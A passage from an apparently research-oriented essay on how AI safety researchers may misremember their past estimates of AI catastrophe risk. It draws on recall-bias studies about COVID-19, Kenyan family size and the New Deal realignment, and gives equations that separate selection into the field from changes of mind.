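In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further. A *New Yorker* article from November 2015 quotes him as expecting it no sooner than 2070, then 55 years away. The two statements are consistent, especially since his forecast may have shortened between 2015 and 2023, and they show no sign that he exaggerated his change of mind. But the older article also shows that he was already worried in 2015, when he said he expected political systems to use the technology to terrorize people. Retelling his story as though he saw no danger until 2023 exaggerates a change that Hinton himself described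 more narrowly.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might come much sooner. *MIT Technology Review* had interviewed him in January 2016 under the headline "Will Machines Eliminate Us?" The magazine wrote in its introduction that people who feared dangerously intelligent machines misunderstood the state of the science. This supports his account that he used to be much less concerned. But neither source gives a probability of catastrophe, so his p(doom) in 2016 could have been a tenth of a percent or several percent.

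In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls that in 2013, at something like a picnic, someone from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute mentioned AI risk to him. He laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. There is no reason to doubt the story, but no public record of the conversation exists to check it against. Like most remembered episodes, it also doesn't show what probability he would have given at the time, since people laugh at a 5% risk as well as at an impossible one. His published estimates begin in 2021, when he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He later raised this to more than 10%, but how his view changed before 2021 is known only from memory.

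The records support Hinton's and Bengio's accounts of when they expected advanced AI, but two cases are weak evidence about the field. Famous people may also remember their predictions unusually well, because journalists keep reminding them of what they said. Most people in AI safety have never been interviewed about their first impressions, and their accounts are more like Carlsmith's account of the picnic.

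### When to expect each error

The formula suggests looking for whatever makes people assume too much or too little change. When an estimate rises by a point or two every few months, no single event marks the change and the person may never notice it, so they assume too little. A course, a shocking demonstration or a familiar story gives people a reason to assume a large change, whether or not their estimate moved much.

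| Circumstance | Likely error | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A shift the person didn't notice | Hides change | Found for party identification and for opinions that experimenters changed |
| A course meant to improve people | Exaggerates change | Found by Conway and Ross for study skills; medical trainees rated their earlier selves higher instead |
| A past that feels far away | Exaggerates improvement | Found by Wilson and Ross for personal traits; later results are mixed |
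| A marked turning point | Exaggerates change | Inferred from Ross's account |
| A well-known convert's story | Exaggerates change, if the story is one of sudden change | Sociologists have documented the shared stories; an effect on remembered probabilities is an inference |

None of this evidence concerns p(doom). The experiments on hidden change come closest, because they asked people to recall opinions. The experiments on exaggerated change mostly asked about skills and traits, where people know which direction counts as improvement. A student who takes a study skills course expects to get better at studying, but someone who takes a course on AI risk could reasonably expect to become either more or less worried.

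Many people in the field have probably been through more than one of these circumstances. Suppose a researcher joined with a risk estimate of 10%, drifted up to 26% over three years without noticing, and then rose to 30% after seeing a new model at work. She remembers the model vividly and assumes it caused the whole change. If she thinks it raised her estimate by five points, she will recall having joined at 25%, and if she thinks it raised it by 25 points, she will recall 5%. In both cases, she may remember the model accurately but be wrong about how much it changed her estimate.

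## How identity affects the memory of past risk estimates

Two researchers whose risk estimates both rose from 10% to 30% may remember their starting points differently. One, who likes to think he saw the danger early, recalls 25%, while the other, who likes to think she was hard to convince, recalls 5%. This would be motivated recall, in which what people would like to have believed affects what they remember believing. Nobody seems to have tested it on p(doom), but there is good evidence from COVID-19, another risk that divided people into camps.

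### Recalled COVID-19 risk

*Historical Narratives about the COVID-19 Pandemic are Motivationally Biased* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies of 10,776 people in 11 countries. Only 5,655 of them tried to recall their own earlier answers. The other 5,121 estimated what people in their country had thought in 2020, which is a much less direct test of memory.

In the summer of 2020 or the following winter, 1,644 German adults in the first study rated their chance of catching the virus from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). In late 2022 they rated it again and tried to recall their first rating. To help them remember, the researchers described the state of the pandemic at the time of that rating and showed them a graph of cases. The survey also covered the severity of an infection, trust in government and science, mask wearing and other topics.

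Each person therefore supplied an original rating (P), a current rating (C) and a recalled rating (R). The researchers fitted an equation that predicts the recalled rating from the other two:

R = constant + 0.74C + 0.16P

If two people gave the same rating in 2020 but differed by two points in 2022, the equation predicts that their recalled ratings will differ by 1.48 points. If they differed by two points in 2020 but agreed in 2022, the predicted difference is only 0.32 points. People's recalled ratings were a much better guide to their 2022 views than to their 2020 views.

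The 0.16 was not significantly different from zero, but its confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.57, so the result doesn't show that people remembered nothing. The equation also let both weights vary with vaccination status, and the two weights reported here apparently describe unvaccinated people, not the whole sample.

The constant matters most for the question of identity. It captures any tendency to recall a rating as too high or too low, whatever the person's original and current ratings were. Sprengholz and colleagues call this directional bias. Adding it, as d, to the weight of the present (w) gives a fuller account of a recalled estimate:

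R = P + w(C − P) + d

If a researcher's p(doom) hasn't changed, C − P is zero, so her current estimate can't distort her memory of the earlier one. Directional bias still can, because a person who has always said 20% may want to have said 30%.

### Opposite errors in the two camps

Vaccinated people remembered rating infection as more likely than they originally had, with an average recalled rating of 4.30 compared with an original average of 3.68. The error was larger among those who identified more strongly with being vaccinated, which the survey measured with statements about things like being proud of it. Among unvaccinated people, those who identified more strongly recalled lower ratings.

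The reported coefficients imply that each point of identification, on a seven-point scale, raised the recalled rating by about 0.16 points among vaccinated people and lowered it by 0.14 among unvaccinated people. Within either group, the recalled ratings of the most and least strongly identified people, who are six points apart on the scale, would therefore differ by almost a point even if their actual ratings had matched in both 2020 and 2022.

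Few of these people, if any, could have had a vaccine when they gave their original ratings. They formed the identity later, yet it predicted how they remembered those ratings. Someone who spent years doubting that AI was dangerous and then joined an AI safety organization is in a similar position.

The general tendency to remember past views as closer to present ones doesn't easily explain the pattern, since it should depend on people's ratings, not on which group they belong to. People who remembered more risk and more trust than they had reported also tended to think the government's measures had been appropriate, although the correlation was modest, at 0.24. Sprengholz and colleagues concluded that people remember the past in a way that suits their side, but they couldn't tell how much identity shapes memory or the reverse.

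### A warning, a lottery and 25 euros

If people misremember because they want to, a good enough reason to be accurate might improve their recall. In January 2023, the researchers asked 3,105 people in Germany and Austria to recall their answers from December 2021. One group could win 100 euros in a lottery, and more accurate recall improved their chances. Another group read about errors in other people's recall, and a third received neither the incentive nor the information.

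Neither the lottery nor the information made recall significantly more accurate, but both were weak interventions. If only the lottery group shared in the draw, the prize came to about ten cents per person. People given the information first guessed how many of 100 participants in another study had underestimated their earlier answers, then saw a figure that varied at random from 10% to 90%. Those who saw 10% had little reason to distrust their own memory, and nobody was told that they probably remembered their old views as too close to their present ones. The researchers' tests also didn't rule out effects large enough to matter.

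A July 2023 experiment tested a larger payment with 906 vaccinated Germans, who recalled answers they had given in the summer and autumn of 2021. Half of them could win 25 euros. A computer picked one of each person's recalled answers, and an exact match with the original guaranteed the prize. On a seven-point question, each point of error cut the chance of winning by about 17 percentage points.

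The directional bias for the chance of infection was 1.60 points without the bonus and 1.22 points with it, so about three quarters of the bias remained. Across six questions about the pandemic, the bonus reduced directional bias by 0.35 points and increased the weight of the original rating by 0.08.

The researchers also asked what time of day people had taken the 2021 survey, a neutral fact that nobody has much reason to distort. The bonus didn't significantly improve recall of it. In *Learning from the past?* (2023), a short summary for clinicians, the same researchers conclude from the bonus results that the distortion did not result from "mere forgetfulness".

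### Whether the errors need a motive

The neutral question supports that conclusion less strongly than it first appears to. The bonus increased the weight of the true time of day by 0.09, slightly more than the 0.08 for the pandemic questions. Only the smaller increase was significant, but the pandemic analysis used 5,360 answers, while the neutral question had at most 906. On this measure, there is no sign that money helped more when people had a motive. The results for directional bias support the conclusion better. The bonus reduced that bias by 0.35 points for the pandemic questions and changed it by 0.12 for the time of day. A direct test of the difference between those two figures would be more convincing than finding that one is significant and the other isn't.

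Effort could also explain the result. Someone with 25 euros at stake may think harder about where she was in 2021 and whom she was avoiding, and so rely less on how she feels now. Thinking harder would help less with the time of a survey, because she may no longer remember it at all. Conlon (2024), in *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, makes the general point that payment can make people more accurate even if they never tried to hold a biased belief.

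One effect of the bonus for accuracy is hard to explain if a motive distorted people's memories. Vaccinated people who identified strongly with their status remembered being less inclined to call the pandemic measures exaggerated. If they remembered it this way because they wanted to have supported the measures, paying them for accuracy should have made them recall more criticism, but the bonus made people recall less.

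A person can also use her identity to infer an estimate she has forgotten. A proudly vaccinated woman may reason that people like her took the virus seriously from the start, and an unvaccinated man may reason that people like him never did. Their errors would go in opposite directions and be larger the more strongly they identified with their vaccination status, even if neither cared what the answer was. To test this, researchers could ask them to guess the original rating of a stranger with the same vaccination status and the same attachment to it. If they made the same errors about strangers, pride in their own past wouldn't be needed to explain the errors.

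Imperfect measurement could also produce part of the pattern. Two people may both circle 4 today although one is slightly more worried, and vaccination status may indicate which. Vaccination status would then help predict their recalled ratings simply because it reflects a difference in their present views that their identical ratings don't show.

The camps also differ in other ways. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that common experiments on political motives often also change other things that affect reasoning. Sprengholz and colleagues' comparison is more vulnerable to this problem because they couldn't assign anyone to be vaccinated. The two camps probably read different news and talked to different people after 2020, and either difference could have affected what they remembered.

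People may also remember one thing and report another. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that people often misreport beliefs even when they have a financial reason to tell the truth. Some participants may have remembered their rating all along and admitted to it only because of the 25 euros.

### Parents who had wanted fewer children

A study in Kenya has stronger evidence of a motive, although payment had almost the opposite effect there. *Selective Memory around Big Life Decisions* (Müller, 2022) used a survey that asked 3,936 people, at about age 22, how many children they wanted. Ten or eleven years later, they said how many they wanted now and tried to recall their first answer. In predicting the number they recalled, their current wish had a weight of 0.58, close to the corrected figures for beliefs about spanking, and their original wish had a weight of 0.40.

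By then, 29% had more children than they had originally wanted. To remember accurately, these parents would have to accept that they hadn't planned for one of their children. Müller paid some participants up to two thirds of their typical hourly earnings for correct recall.

| | Correct without payment | Correct with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Parents with more children than they once wanted | 24% | 26% |
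| Everyone else | 34% | 44% |

Payment also made both groups 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to remember who had been vice president of Kenya at the time of the first survey. Both groups spent an extra 10 to 12 seconds on each question when they could earn money, so a difference in effort doesn't explain why payment improved the first group's memory of their wishes so little. Müller suggests that these parents had partly forgotten something they didn't want to know.

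Researchers in Germany inferred a motive because payment improved recall of a sensitive subject, while Müller inferred one in Kenya because payment didn't improve recall. Both could be right, since payment may help people retrieve a memory they are avoiding but not one they have lost. But if either result counts as evidence of a motive, the effect of payment can't be the main test for one. The Kenyan contrast between the groups and questions was also only suggestive (p = 0.1).

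Müller's other evidence doesn't depend on how people respond to payment for accuracy. People who had exactly as many children as they once wanted were half as likely to underestimate that number as people who were still one child short. For those who had reached their number, an underestimate would have implied that one of their children was unplanned. It isn't obvious why a general pull toward the present would change at that point.

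Müller also offered to show participants their original answers if they reminded the interviewer at the end. A small payment raised the share who did so by 20 percentage points among people who had no more children than they had wanted, but by only 8 points among those who had more. Some parents apparently gave up money to avoid seeing their answers. The difference appeared in the first wave of interviews but not the second, perhaps because the second interviews were shorter and left less time to forget the offer.

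Experiments that randomize what people have to remember give stronger evidence about cause. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave people partly random feedback on an intelligence test, so chance helped determine who got bad news. A month later, people remembered good news more accurately than bad. *Motivated Memory in Economics* (Amelio and Zimmermann, 2023) reports that larger rewards for accuracy greatly reduced this difference, as did telling people in advance about a later test. Amelio and Zimmermann also warn that such studies always test two assumptions together: that people have something they want to believe, and that they use memory to keep believing it.

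People who enjoy talking about their successes may end up with a flattering memory without wishing to deceive themselves. Conlon had people list classes in which they had done well or badly, then randomly assigned them to discuss some of their successes or some of their failures with a chatbot. A week later, they could name 72% of the classes they had discussed and 46% of the rest. Those who had discussed successes also thought that a larger share of their original list had been successes. When people could choose, 45% wanted to discuss only successes and 10% only failures, but almost nobody mentioned that this might affect their memory.

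### What AI safety researchers might prefer to remember

People who worried about AI early can seem to have had foresight, especially if few others took the subject seriously at the time, while careful skeptics can seem to have had high standards because only strong evidence could have changed their minds. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) argues that motivated reasoning is more likely when a belief is central to someone's identity, and that the important belief may underlie the one researchers measure. A p(doom) of 30% may matter less to someone than being a person who sees things early or follows the evidence.

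Each kind of pride would push a recalled estimate in its own direction.

| What the person is proud of | If the estimate rose | If it stayed the same | If it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having worried early | Up | Up | Up |
| Having been a careful skeptic | Down | Down | Down |
| Changing their mind when the evidence changes | Down | Either way | Up |
| Having been steady | Up | No push | Down |

The last row matches what consistency bias would produce without any motive, so the direction of the errors doesn't show whether they come from pride in being steady or an ordinary failure to notice change. People whose estimates rose are also poor subjects for detecting pride in early worry, because their current estimates would raise their recalled ones anyway. People whose estimates stayed the same would be more informative, because if they remember having been more worried than they were, their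 current estimates can't explain the error.

People's jobs can also give them a motive to misremember their estimates. Suppose two friends put the risk at 15% in 2021. One left a well-paid career for a small AI safety nonprofit, and the other joined a company building advanced AI. The first may find her sacrifice easier to justify if she remembers having said 30%. The second may be more comfortable remembering 5%, because it is awkward to have joined an industry he thought had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Müller's parents had similarly made a major decision that no longer matched what they remembered wanting. But if the friend at the company says he joined because he was worried and wanted to make the technology safer, he would have reason to remember a high number.

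These errors can cancel out in an average and still distort a comparison between groups. Suppose everyone in the field went from 10% to 30%, and their current estimates shift their memories halfway, to 20%. If half are proud of having worried early and add 5 points, while the other half are proud of their skepticism and subtract 5, the average recalled estimate is still 20%, which hides the effect of identity. But the first half would remember starting at 25% and the second at 15%, although everyone started at 10%. Something similar happened in Kenya. The original answers showed that women were 42% more likely than men to have more children than they had wanted, but the recalled answers showed that they were 85% more likely.

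Conlon's experiment suggests that retelling a story could have a similar effect. A researcher who often explains in interviews how she came to worry about AI rehearses her early worries, and may forget the months when she hardly thought about them. A convert who is often asked what changed his mind rehearses his doubts. To separate this effect from pride, researchers could compare people who care equally about having been early but differ in how often they have told their story in public.

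They could also adapt Müller's offer by asking researchers with a dated estimate whether they want to see it. If those most attached to their account of themselves are the most likely to decline, that would suggest a motive more directly than paying for accuracy would, although some will decline because they are busy.

### How close the COVID-19 comparison is

Vaccination divided people into two clear groups, which in Germany were often hostile to each other, but AI safety has no comparable division. The same person can be proud of having worried before most people did and of having resisted weaker arguments before that, and these motives would bias her memory in opposite directions. Researchers would have to ask people what they value about their own histories rather than infer it from their jobs.

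The question was also different. The Germans recalled how they had rated their own risk of catching a virus, on a seven-point scale, roughly two years earlier. By then they had lived through the pandemic, so hindsight bias may account for some of the errors, particularly if the two camps drew different lessons from it. AI safety researchers recall a probability they gave for the whole world, often after a longer time and without knowing how things will turn out.

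There seems to be no direct replication of the German studies. A later Norwegian study illustrates a different danger, that recall can make a group look unusual when it isn't. In *Perceived infection risk, infection exposure, and compliance to infection control measures*, Sætrevik, Cox and colleagues (2025) asked 88 of Norway's first COVID-19 patients, about six months after they fell ill, how they had seen the risk beforehand. Their average was 2.41, against 2.84 for a national sample surveyed in March 2020, which suggests that people who thought the risk was low were more likely to catch the virus. But 75 emergency room patients who had never had COVID-19 also looked back from the autumn, and on a longer set of questions their average was almost the same as that of the COVID-19 patients (2.57 against 2.59). The low figures may therefore come partly from looking back. They may also reflect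 timing, because the national sample answered after Norway's lockdown began and the patients were describing the weeks before it or before their illness.

Memory alone might explain a difference between the estimates safety researchers recall and those other AI researchers gave in a survey from the year the safety researchers joined the field. A better comparison would use estimates that AI researchers outside the safety field recall from that same year.

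Many people in AI safety also care about being accurate and have practice putting numbers on their beliefs. That could reduce motivated recall, since remembering accurately would fit how they see themselves. But a field that respects people for admitting mistakes also gives them a reason to remember being more wrong than they were. For example, a researcher who always said 30% may come to believe that she once said 5%.

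## How faulty recall confuses selection with changes of mind

Misremembered estimates are most misleading when someone averages them to explain why a field is worried. By asking AI safety researchers for their current and original estimates, a survey team can split the gap between the field and everyone else into two parts: how much more worried than others the researchers were when they joined, and how much more worried they have become since. If the researchers' memories err in the same direction, the team will count some of one part as the other, although the total will still be right.

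### An equation for the recalled estimate

The earlier equation with directional bias, R = P + w(C − P) + d, can be rearranged to show the weight on each estimate:

R = a + (1 − w)P + wC + e

Here *a* replaces *d* as the constant shift, which now comes from a shared story about how people's views change. The shift is negative if people assume they used to be less worried. The last term, *e*, is random error, which largely cancels out in averages.

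To find how much change people will report, subtract R from C:

C − R = C − a − (1 − w)P − wC − e

C − R = (1 − w)(C − P) − a − e

People therefore report only a fraction of their true change, 1 − w, plus or minus a constant that doesn't depend on how much they changed. If w is 0.75, a true rise of 20 points shrinks to 5. If a is −10, everyone reports an extra rise of 10 points, including people whose estimates never changed.

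Now suppose that people outside the field give an average estimate of O, and that nobody has left the field. Using averages for P and C, the gap between the field and outsiders is:

C − O = (P − O) + (C − P)

The first bracket is selection and the second is within-person change. A survey team that has no record of P has to use R instead, so the apparent selection is R − O and the apparent change is C − R. Selection is then too large by w(C − P) + a, and change is too small by the same amount. Because the two still add up to C − O, checking the arithmetic will not reveal the mistake.

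### Two fields with misleading memories

The table applies this to two invented fields. Outsiders average 10% and members now average 30% in both, but the members got there differently.

| | Everyone changed | Nobody changed |
|---|---|---|
| Average original estimate (P) | 10% | 30% |
| Average current estimate (C) | 30% | 30% |
| Weight of the present (w) | 0.75 | Any value |
| Constant shift (a) | 0 | −10 points |
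| Average recalled estimate (R) | 25% | 20% |
| True split of the gap | 0 points selection, 20 change | 20 points selection, 0 change |
| Apparent split of the gap | 15 points selection, 5 change | 10 points selection, 10 change |

In the field where everyone changed their minds, members joined with the same estimate as outsiders and later tripled it. Their recalled estimates make 15 points of the 20-point gap look like selection. This calculation uses a weight of 0.75, the uncorrected figure from the spanking experiments. With the lower figure of 0.65, 13 points would still look like selection.

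Members of the second field have always said 30%, but they tell a familiar story about having been skeptical at first, so they remember saying 20%. The gap between the fields is entirely due to selection, but half of it now looks like the effect of evidence. Anyone who compared the two surveys would also conclude that members of the second field had changed their minds twice as much as members of the first.

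The error isn't obvious, because a 15-point gap at entry is believable. Before the Harvard talk, the audience's estimates were already far higher than those of AI researchers, which Kestin and Soares attributed partly to who chose to attend. Selection can therefore be strong enough to produce the apparent result in the first field, even though it played no part in the actual result.

### Opposite histories behind the same answers

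Suppose a survey finds that members recall an average of 25% and now say 30%. The obvious reading is that they joined at 25% and rose a little. But the same two numbers fit very different histories:

| Original estimate | Weight of the present | Constant shift | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 | Up 5 points |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0 | Up 20 points |
| 30% | Any value | −5 points | None |
| 40% | 0.5 | −10 points | Down 10 points |

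The equation has three unknowns, P, w and a, but the survey supplies only R and C. Statisticians would call the unknowns unidentified, because even unlimited data of this kind couldn't determine them. The survey does show exactly what members now believe about their past.

A larger sample doesn't help. Suppose three researchers all joined at 10%, now say 20%, 30% and 50%, and recall their first estimate with a weight of 0.75 on their current one. They will recall 17.5%, 25% and 40%. Three others with the same current estimates, who joined at 17.5%, 25% and 40% and remember it perfectly, would give the same six answers. A thousand people of either kind would produce the same pattern, in which those who remember joining most worried are the most worried now. A survey team might take this as strong evidence that first impressions last, even if everyone surveyed was like the first group and had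 started with the same estimate.

To choose between these histories, researchers need information from outside the survey, such as dated records for some members. They could also assume a value for w, but then the result would depend largely on that assumption.

### The voters who made the Democrats a majority

Political scientists ran into this problem when they tried to explain the New Deal realignment, in which the Democrats replaced the Republicans as America's majority party. The Democrats could have gained mainly from people who had never voted before (the mobilization hypothesis) or from Republicans who switched (the conversion hypothesis). Mobilization corresponds to selection into a field, and conversion to individuals changing their minds.

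Kristi Andersen made the most thorough case for mobilization. *Sources of the New Deal Realignment* (Campbell, 1985) recounts that her case rested mainly on surveys from 1952 to 1972 in which people recalled which party they used to support. According to these memories, Democrats already outnumbered Republicans in 1920, and by nearly two to one among young voters in 1924, even though the Democratic presidential candidate won only 28.8% of the vote that year.

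Forgotten conversions would produce figures like these, and many people could have forgotten theirs. In 1976, only 6% of Americans said they had ever switched between the two parties, but Niemi and colleagues estimated that as many as a fifth might have done so. They called this correction extremely tenuous.

Polls from the 1920s and 1930s avoid the problem of memory. Erikson and Tedin (1981), in *The 1928–1936 Partisan Realignment*, used them to show that new voters were only slightly more Democratic than people who had voted before. They calculated that new voters accounted for 4.9 points of a 27.7-point rise in the Democratic vote, or 18%, and conversion for the other 82%.

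Campbell used the same polls and attributed 64% of the shift to mobilization. One reason for the difference is that Erikson and Tedin counted people who first voted in 1928 as established voters by 1932, although they had joined the electorate during the realignment. Erikson and Tedin also compared new voters with established voters in the same election, so their method would have attributed none of the shift to new voters if both groups had ended up equally Democratic.

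Campbell instead compared both groups with the Democrats' average vote of 37.5% from 1904 to 1924. In the three elections of the realignment, people who had voted before 1928 averaged 48.8% for the Democrats, a rise of 11.3 points. Those who entered the electorate from 1928 onward averaged 57.5%, 20 points above the old level. Since each group made up about half the electorate by 1936, the earlier voters contributed roughly 5.7 points to the Democrats' gain and the newer voters roughly 10. When Campbell varied the assumptions, the share of the gain due to mobilization ranged from 58% to 67%.

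The same choice of baseline would affect a study of AI safety. Suppose a field that averages 10% doubles in size, with the old members rising to 30% and the recruits arriving at 30%. Recruits account for half of the field's 20-point rise, but comparing them with the old members' current estimates would suggest that recruitment had no effect. Outsiders' estimates can move too. If outsiders said 5% in 2018 and say 10% now, someone who joined at 10% in 2018 had an estimate twice as high as outsiders did. Comparing that person with today's outsiders would hide the selection.

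Andersen had used recalled data to attribute over 60% of the shift to mobilization, nearly the same figure as in Campbell's analysis. Errors in memory can leave a total about right by chance, but nobody could have known that without the old polls.

*The New Deal Realignment in Real Time*, by Norpoth, Sidman and Suong, later changed the picture again by using more polls, nearly 200 from 1937 to 1952, with close to half a million respondents. The Democrats had a huge lead in March 1937, soon after Franklin Roosevelt's landslide reelection, but Republicans had almost caught up by 1940. The Democrats gained a lasting lead only in 1948, helped most by people who came of age in the 1940s. Many of the conversions of the 1930s were therefore temporary. Someone who converted and then went back might well have told an interviewer in 1960 that she had never changed.

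### People who left before the survey

Electorates also lose voters, and the resulting change in party support can look like persuasion. According to Campbell, Andersen suspected that older voters were disproportionately Republican, so researchers might mistake the effect of their deaths for voters switching parties. Campbell had no data on this and assumed that deaths affected both parties equally. A young field loses few people to old age, but many leave for other jobs, and their estimates of AI risk may influence whether they leave.

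Suppose half of a group of recruits join AI safety with a risk estimate of 10% and the other half with an estimate of 30%. Nobody changes their mind, but after a few years everyone in the first half has left. The average estimate has risen from 20% to 30%, and the people who remain correctly say they have always thought 30%.

In this case recall is perfect, and the survey correctly shows that nobody changed their mind. But it makes the recruits look more worried than they were, because their true average was 20%, not 30%. With outsiders at 10%, half of the 20-point gap between current members and outsiders comes from who joined and half from who left. A field that attracts only worried people has a different problem from one that attracts a mixture and loses the calmer half, but you can't tell which has happened by surveying only current members.

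Departures are more misleading when they follow a change of mind. Suppose that all the recruits join at 20% and study the arguments for three years. Half become more worried, rise to 30% and stay, while the other half become less worried, fall to 10% and leave. Those who stay accurately remember joining at 20%, and each reports a rise of ten points. The average change among all the recruits was zero, but an outsider who hears only from those who stayed could easily conclude that studying the arguments makes people more worried.

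A complete account of the gap therefore has three parts. With J for the average original estimate of everyone who joined, and P for the average original estimate of those who stayed, it is:

C − O = (J − O) + (P − J) + (C − P)

The parts are selection at entry, selection through departures, and change among the people who stayed. In the two examples, with outsiders at 10%, they come to:

| | Nobody changed, calmer half left | Half rose, half fell and left |
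|---|---|---|
| Selection at entry (J − O) | 10 points | 10 points |
| Selection through departures (P − J) | 10 points | 0 points |
| Change among those who stayed (C − P) | 0 points | 10 points |
| Average change among all recruits | 0 points | 0 points |

Departures appear as zero in the second example because the people who left had joined with the same estimate as everyone else. Their leaving still affected the result, since a survey of current members would miss everyone whose estimate had fallen. Even dated records of every current member's original estimate wouldn't correct this. Researchers would have to find the people who left and ask them what they think now.

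Faulty memory can add another error. In the second example, a weight of 0.75 would make the people who stayed recall 27.5% instead of 20%, so they would report a rise of 2.5 points instead of 10. That is closer to the average change of zero for all the recruits, but only because the recall error offsets most of the selection error.

### Where the equation is too simple

The equation gives everyone the same weight, but the weight may depend on how far a person moved. Suppose everyone joined the field with an estimate of 10%. Half rose to 40%, noticed the change, and have a weight of 0.2. The other half drifted to 20% without noticing and have a weight of 1. The first group recalls starting at 16% and the second at 20%, for an average of 18%. Applying the average weight of 0.6 to the average rise of 20 points would give 22%. The average weight therefore exaggerates how much change is lost in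 the field's recall, because the people who changed most remember best.

The direction of the change may matter too. In *Do you remember?*, Godlonton, Hernandez and Murphy compared what farmers in Central America reported in 2012 with what the same farmers remembered a year later. Errors in ratings such as happiness and stress were generally larger after positive changes, while errors in income, wages and working hours were generally larger after negative ones.

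If people recalled p(doom) in a similar way, their errors could create a false trend. Suppose everyone joined the field at 20%, then half rose to 30%, half fell to 10%, and nobody left. If recall gave the current estimate a weight of 0.8 after a rise and 0.4 after a fall, the two groups would remember starting at 28% and 16%. The average recalled estimate would be 22%, so the field would seem to have become slightly less worried, even though its average stayed at 20%.

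The equation also assumes that the weights on the original and current estimates add up to 1, so that people replace whatever they forget about their old view with their present one. Godlonton, Hernandez and Paz (2021), in *Can Survey Design Reduce Anchoring Bias in Recall Data?*, tested a similar equation without this assumption on farmers in Malawi. The farmers reported their maize harvest and their happiness in 2015. In 2016 they reported the new figures and recalled the old ones. For maize, the weight was 0.12 on the original report and 0.17 on the current one. For happiness, the weights were about zero and 0.20.

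These weights add up to far less than 1. Some of the shortfall probably comes from careless answers, which weaken any relationship between two reports. People who have forgotten a number can also guess something typical, without relying much on their past or present views. If AI safety researchers did this, the recalled figures would mostly reflect what the field believes about newcomers.

Suppose researchers give the same weights as the maize farmers, 0.12 and 0.17, and the remaining 0.71 goes to a common belief that newcomers say 10%. Someone who has always said 30% will recall about 16%, while someone who rose from 10% to 30% will recall about 13%. Their answers are close even though only one of them changed their estimate.

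A high estimate of w can therefore come from forgetting the past rather than from a strong pull of the present. Godlonton and colleagues also compared the error in recalled happiness with the change in reported happiness. The error rose by 0.62 points for each point of change, which in the simple equation would mean a w of 0.62. But both quantities are calculated by subtracting the 2015 report, so an unusually high 2015 report lowers both and makes them move together. If happiness varied equally in both years, a weight of zero on the past and 0.20 on the present would produce a figure of about 0.60.

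Two systematic errors can also cancel out on average. If everyone joined at 10% and the average is now 30%, a weight of 0.75 raises the average recalled estimate by 15 points, and a constant shift of −15 points brings it back to 10%. That average would be exactly right, but individual memories could still be wrong. Someone who rose to 20% would recall 2.5%, and someone who rose to 40% would recall 17.5%, although both joined at 10%.

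### Percentage points or odds

These examples all measure change in percentage points, but another common scale is log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Equal increases in log-odds multiply the odds by equal factors.

When a memory moves halfway, the recalled figure can depend heavily on the scale. A researcher who went from 1% to 50% and has a weight of 0.5 might recall 25.5% if the scale is percentage points, or about 9% if it is log-odds. The log-odds midpoint is about 9% because the odds grow roughly tenfold from 1% to 9% and again from 9% to 50%. The difference is much smaller in the main example. With a weight of 0.75, someone who went from 10% to 30% recalls 25% on the percentage-point scale and about 23% on the log-odds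 scale.

Even with perfect records, the choice between percentage points and log-odds affects how much of the gap is attributed to selection and how much to changes of mind. Suppose outsiders say 1%, recruits join at 10%, and members now say 50%. In percentage points, selection accounts for 9 of the 49 points, or 18%. But the recruits' odds are 11 times the outsiders' odds, and the members' odds are 9 times the recruits', so in log-odds selection accounts for just over half the gap.

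Log-odds are the better scale for measuring how much evidence it took to bring people to their current view. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a given piece of evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor if they agree on how strong it is. Percentage points are better for measuring how much harm people expect, since going from 10% to 50% adds far more expected deaths than going from 1% to 10%. Neither argument shows which scale people's memories follow, and nobody seems to have tested this for p(doom).

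Log-odds handle the constant shift more sensibly. Subtracting ten points from an estimate of 5% gives an impossible −5%. On the log-odds scale, a shift that turns 30% into 20% turns 5% into 3%. But answers of exactly 0% or 100% can't be expressed on that scale, and it magnifies differences among tiny probabilities. A move from 0.1% to 1% counts slightly more than a move from 10% to 50%, although many people who say 0.1% may just mean "very unlikely". A few careless answers near zero could change the average more than a real change of mind by someone in the middle.

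## Testing, improving and correcting recalled estimates

Nobody seems to have asked people in AI safety to recall an old risk estimate and then checked their answers against a record. Searches of preprints and the open web for surveys of AI researchers and panels of AI forecasters found no such study. The searches did not cover the reader surveys run by LessWrong, an online forum where many people in the field write, so there may be an exception there. Several research teams already hold dated forecasts from people they could question again, and two teams could have run a test by adding a single question.

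### Two surveys that were one question short

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 researchers who had answered an AI survey in spring 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people to their earlier answers. To their knowledge, nobody had recontacted the respondents to an AI forecasting survey before. One question was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 49 people's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second, a little over three years later. In such a small group, the 14-year shift wasn't statistically significant.

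The main results include no remembered forecasts. If the second questionnaire had also asked people what they answered in 2016, those with perfect memories would have recalled about 2062. If memory for dates works like memory for beliefs about spanking, with a weight of 0.75 on the present, they would have recalled 2072 or 2073. People who assumed that progress in AI must have brought everyone's forecasts forward would have recalled a date after 2076, although the group's forecasts had actually moved later.

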